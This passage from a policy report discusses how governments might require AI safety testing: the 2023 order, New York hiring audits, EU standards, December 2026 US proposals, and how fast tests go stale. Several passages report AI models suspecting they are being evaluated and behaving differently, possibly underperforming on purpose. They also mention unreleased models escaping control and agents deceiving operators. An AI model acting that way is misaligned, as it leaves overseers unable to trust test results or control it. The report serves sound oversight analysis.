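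Much of the case for waiting rests on analogy. GOSIP fixed the details of network applications too early, and an AI form might make the same mistake, but a regulator can delete a field from a document far more easily than a company can replace a network. The attestation form and certified health records suggest that suppliers can meet a requirement without much changing in practice, but they do not prove that model cards will fail in the same way. The direct record is short. The health software rule is the only one of these formats whose final outcome is known, and it ended before anyone had established whether it changed hospitals' choices.

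Governments could make the formats comparable by standardising only a small core of fields, such as the exact model version, its intended uses and known limits, which tests it passed or failed, and who ran them. Those facts are likely to stay useful as models change, and few of them are trade secrets. More specialised fields and narrow safety tests could have expiry dates. For each field, the government should name an office that will read the answer and can demand a correction. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* envisages independent auditors checking developers' safety claims much as accounting firms check company accounts. Auditors would need agreed definitions for this, which is a stronger reason to standardise the core than making model cards look alike.

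## AI safety evaluations: what the first requirements and tests show

An AI safety evaluation measures what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, or how it behaves, such as whether it deceives its users. Developers publish many evaluation results, but governments have seldom required them to run tests or allow outside tests. For about a year, the U.S. federal government made developers report their results. New York City requires audits of hiring software, and the European Union has postponed its testing requirements for high-risk systems.

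### Reporting to Washington, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 mostly instructed federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies it as applying mainly to government. One part applied to developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department how it protected the model's weights and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which people look for dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards.

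The order set no pass mark. A developer that found a dangerous ability had to report it but could still release the model, and one that did little testing had little to report. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Mondaq, 2026), less than 15 months after the order was signed.

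The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they revealed a risk or delayed a release. The order's end is better evidence about its legal basis than about testing. Like the software attestation, the order rested on a president's instruction, which the next president could cancel in a day.

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or screens job applicants, since July 2023. An employer using such software must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its software has a low one.

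In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own software does so. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer with no such software from one that reads the law narrowly or ignores it, so the study cannot give a compliance rate. The city cannot give one either. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors looking at the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

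How much an employer relies on its software is a matter of opinion. Most proposals for frontier AI avoid this problem by setting a threshold in revenue or computing power, which officials can check.

### Europe's missing standards

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. For example, these systems must be appropriately accurate and robust. The law leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

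The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU then postponed them to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Companies could in principle have complied without the standards, but each would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant and defend its guess to a regulator. The delay was therefore reasonable once the standards were late. It also shows a drawback of writing a law around results, since no one can enforce such a law until people agree on how to measure the results.

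### Where Washington stood in December 2026

The White House's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs officials to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can ask whether theirs is one. The order allows the government up to 30 days of early access to such models, down from 90 in a May draft, and some in industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported government agreements in early May, separate from the order, to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

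The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There are good reasons to hide the questions in a hacking test, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train models on them. Those reasons are weaker for the rules about who takes part and what happens after a bad result.

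In late September six companies signed a separate accord with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open.

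The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. Each company is therefore due to hire its auditor a month before the deadline for the standards that an auditor might check, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

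Congress had several proposals before it but had passed none of them.

| Proposal | Who would test | Compulsory? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Government, with a classified cyber benchmark | No | In force |
| September accord | An auditor each company hires | No | First deadlines on December 31 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A Department of Energy programme | Yes | Introduced in 2025, not law |
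| S 3952 | Developers, using voluntary standards from NIST's AI centre | No | Introduced, not law |
| Great American AI Act | Developers, under frameworks they publish | Yes | Discussion draft released in June, not law |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside groups | Yes | Principles, no bill text |
| Amodei's plan | Outside auditors and evaluators inside companies | Yes | Outline, no bill text |

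The Great American AI Act is the most detailed of the recent plans. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The draft defines a catastrophe as death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day. For three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate their use. Safety groups objected most to this limit on states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said it would turn the present minimum into a ceiling.

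Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a stricter framework on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and revise them as risks changed. The government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Enforcement was undecided, though a committee aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. Earlier in the year Cantwell had backed S 3952, a bill with voluntary testing standards. The Republican leader, John Thune, was working on a separate bill without her.

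In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and government control over the pace of the most advanced work. The limits on using AI to build better AI include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, though no law requires it.

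Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats then take control of both chambers, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests this could revive legislation that has largely stalled. Cantwell would be in line to lead the Commerce Committee. But the president could veto a bill, so a new majority does not by itself make testing compulsory.

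### How fast a test wears out

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures hacking ability by letting models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1 the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network in every completed run. Both models did original security research to find a way in, since nobody had planted one. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

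The models had some help because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, models advanced from the institute's small network to its hardest one in only about eight months.

GOSIP took 47 months from its first planning meeting to compulsory purchase. If a named AI test stays useful for eight months, officials working at that speed would have to replace it five times before the rule took effect, and the sixth test would have one month of use left. After that, they would need three new tests every two years.

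| Procedure | Months | Number of eight-month test lives |
|---|---|---|
| GOSIP, first meeting to compulsory purchase | 47 | 5.9 |
| EU high-risk rules, request for standards to postponed start | 55 | 6.9 |
| GOSIP, publication of a new version to compulsory use | 18 | 2.3 |
| Orange Book evaluation at C2 or B1, as planned | 12 | 1.5 |
| Government access under the June 2026 order | 1 | 0.1 |

The same division gives the number of tests an agency must have in preparation at once. An agency that takes 12 months to write and approve a test would need one or two in progress. At GOSIP's speed it would need about six, each written for models that did not exist yet.

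Eight months is a rough figure from one institute and one kind of danger. It runs from the first success on an easy network to the report of success on a hard one, so it does not measure how long either test lasted by itself. Tests of biological knowledge or deception may last for a longer or shorter time. The conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because even if tests lasted twice as long, GOSIP's timetable would still have been almost three times the life of a test.

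A test can also remain useful after a model beats it. Passing FIPS 140 means a product is acceptable, whereas success in a hacking test is a warning. The institute said its December result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models' cyber risk as "Critical", the kind of finding that should lead to stronger safeguards. If every later model also succeeds, the test can no longer show which is more dangerous or by how much. But a rule that depends only on whether a model has crossed a threshold can keep the same test for years, provided the threshold is right.

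### Models that suspect a test

AI models increasingly suspect when they are being tested and may change their behavior as a result, which makes the tests less informative about how they normally act. Alignment evaluations check whether a model acts as its developers intend, for instance by giving it a chance to break a rule unobserved. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases.

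A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently, and it may suspect a test without writing so. But the 96% affects how much a clean result can prove. Suppose that testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no misconduct. If the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.3%. If its behaviour when it suspects a test doesn't show how it behaves otherwise, only the 40 runs without suspicion count. Testers can then say with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 7%, so a model that misbehaved in one real task out of 20 could pass.

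A model that detects signs of a test might also deliberately underperform, which would distort measurements of its ability. Publishing a fixed test makes both problems worse, because descriptions of it end up in the training data for later models. NIST earned trust for AES by publishing everything, but an agency testing AI cannot fully do the same. It could publish its methods, scoring rules and retired tests, and show its current scenarios only to a few outside experts. The government similarly let outside experts review Clipper's secret algorithm, but buyers had other reasons to refuse Clipper.

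Besides running tests, evaluators can examine records of how a company's staff use a model, or work inside the company and draw evidence from the model's ordinary tasks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had access to non-public information when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) said its best guess was that Anthropic was right. It attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities at the time, rather than to Anthropic's training or safeguards.

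METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review also depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and METR could not require any changes. A judgement based mainly on models' limited capability may not stay valid for long if models go from an easy hacking test to the hardest one in eight months.

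### Four ways to write the requirement

Legislators could require developers to run a named test, achieve a specified result, submit to testing by an agency that chooses the method, or publish their own testing method. Each option has a precedent in earlier technical mandates.

| Design | Who chooses the test | Precedent | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named test | Officials, in advance | FIPS 140 | No leading federal bill |
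| Required result | Developer | The 2015 order to repair critical flaws within 30 days | EU rules for high-risk systems |
| Testing by an agency | Agency, which can change it | CISA's list of exploited flaws | Cantwell's framework |
| Publication of own method | Developer | The software attestation | Great American AI Act |

A named test makes it easiest to compare developers and to plan ahead, because every developer takes the same test and a small company can budget for it. It also prevents an official from quietly setting a harder test for a firm out of favour. DMARC is the best case for this design because the required setting was simple, stayed the same and was visible from outside. Few dangers from AI have those properties. The Ada compiler tests were regularly updated every 18 months, more than twice the interval between the British results. A named test would suit something that changes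 slowly, such as whether a company keeps its model's activity logs, better than it would suit hacking.

A rule that requires a result doesn't become outdated in that way. The 2015 directive let agencies repair a flaw however they liked, and DHS scanned again to check whether it was gone. An AI law might likewise say that a model must not substantially increase a beginner's chance of making a biological weapon, and that wording could remain unchanged for decades.

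It is hard to prove that a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Suppose that 5% of beginners can complete a harmless but similar task without AI, and officials want to know whether a model doubles that to 10%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual level of statistical significance, would need about 435 people with the model and 435 without. By the time researchers had recruited and observed all 870, the developer might be selling a newer model. Quicker tests would have to replace the trial, and somebody would have to choose them, as the European committees found.

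Under the third design, the law sets the duty but doesn't specify the test, much as CISA can add to its list of exploited flaws without issuing a new directive. An agency testing AI models could add a harder test when a model beat its hardest network, and could disguise its test scenarios from models that try to detect them. The agency wouldn't have to run every test itself. Cantwell's committee aide suggested national security experts for tests involving biological or nuclear weapons, and outside groups for tests of whether AI agents deceive their operators.

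OpenAI's plan for a federal law also includes a stronger public evaluator. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would make NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's leading body for evaluating frontier models. The centre would also measure how far AI systems are improving themselves.

An agency with that much freedom needs staff who understand the newest models. The Common Criteria scheme built up a long backlog after the NSA lost about ten reviewers. Developers also need protection from arbitrary decisions, since officials can misuse a test that they can change overnight. A law could require the agency to give written reasons and allow appeals, with a short deadline so that developers could not use appeals to avoid the test.

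Publication is the lightest of the four requirements and the only one already in force for frontier models in American states. The best argument for it is that developers know their models better than officials do. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others calls the approach "trust but verify", because public bodies are meant to check what companies disclose. Publication also lets different methods compete before a government picks one. METR's review suggests how much a capable outsider can learn from a company's disclosures.

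New York City's audits are a warning about weak verification. The city reviewed 32 employers and found one problem, but it relied more on trust than on checking. The attestation had the same weakness. A developer that publishes its own method can also choose tests its model is likely to do well on. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is meant to limit this by adding regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

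### Binding standards and the charge of capture

Campaigners argue that companies should not have that choice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for enforceable government safety standards. They cited the summer's incidents involving AI agents, whistleblower accounts, and companies' incomplete disclosure of cases in which unreleased models had escaped control. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal law that left states free to do more.

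The history of the attestation and of self-assessment under CMMC supports their distrust of self-reporting. It supports their preferred remedy less clearly, because the government also set the standards in GOSIP and the Orange Book, and both went out of date despite binding rules. They do not say in their letter how officials should choose tests or how often they should replace them.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects to binding rules for a different reason. Replying to Amodei's plan, he raised "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they have only one family of models to test, while companies with many small custom models cannot.

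The arithmetic gives his argument some support. A $5 million yearly evaluation would take 10% of revenue from a company earning $50 million, 1% from one earning $500 million and 0.01% from one earning $50 billion. The Great American AI Act's maximum fine would fall just as unevenly. A company at the Act's $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so a $1 million fine would take most of a day's revenue. The same fine would take less than 1% of a day's revenue from a company a hundred times larger.

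Exempting smaller companies answers much of this, and most of the proposals do so. But Lawfare reports that startups dispute that a $500 million threshold frees them from extra compliance work. For instance, large customers might demand the same evidence from every supplier, as large defence contractors do with CMMC certificates. An exemption also has a drawback because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify until few safeguards remain.

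Commercial motive is a fair reason to examine Amodei's proposals closely. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slower pace. Karpf's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Sacks's, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have little reason to invite evaluators into its own offices or let the government block its training runs, since those measures burden the leader most. But the leader would also benefit if a slower pace kept competitors from catching up, so the proposals alone don't show whether the motive is commercial.

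Regulatory capture can happen without a law. The voluntary framework came out of meetings between officials and the largest developers, and its text stayed secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller labs were unhappy about this. Startups could not read the rules and object to them, as they could with a published bill.
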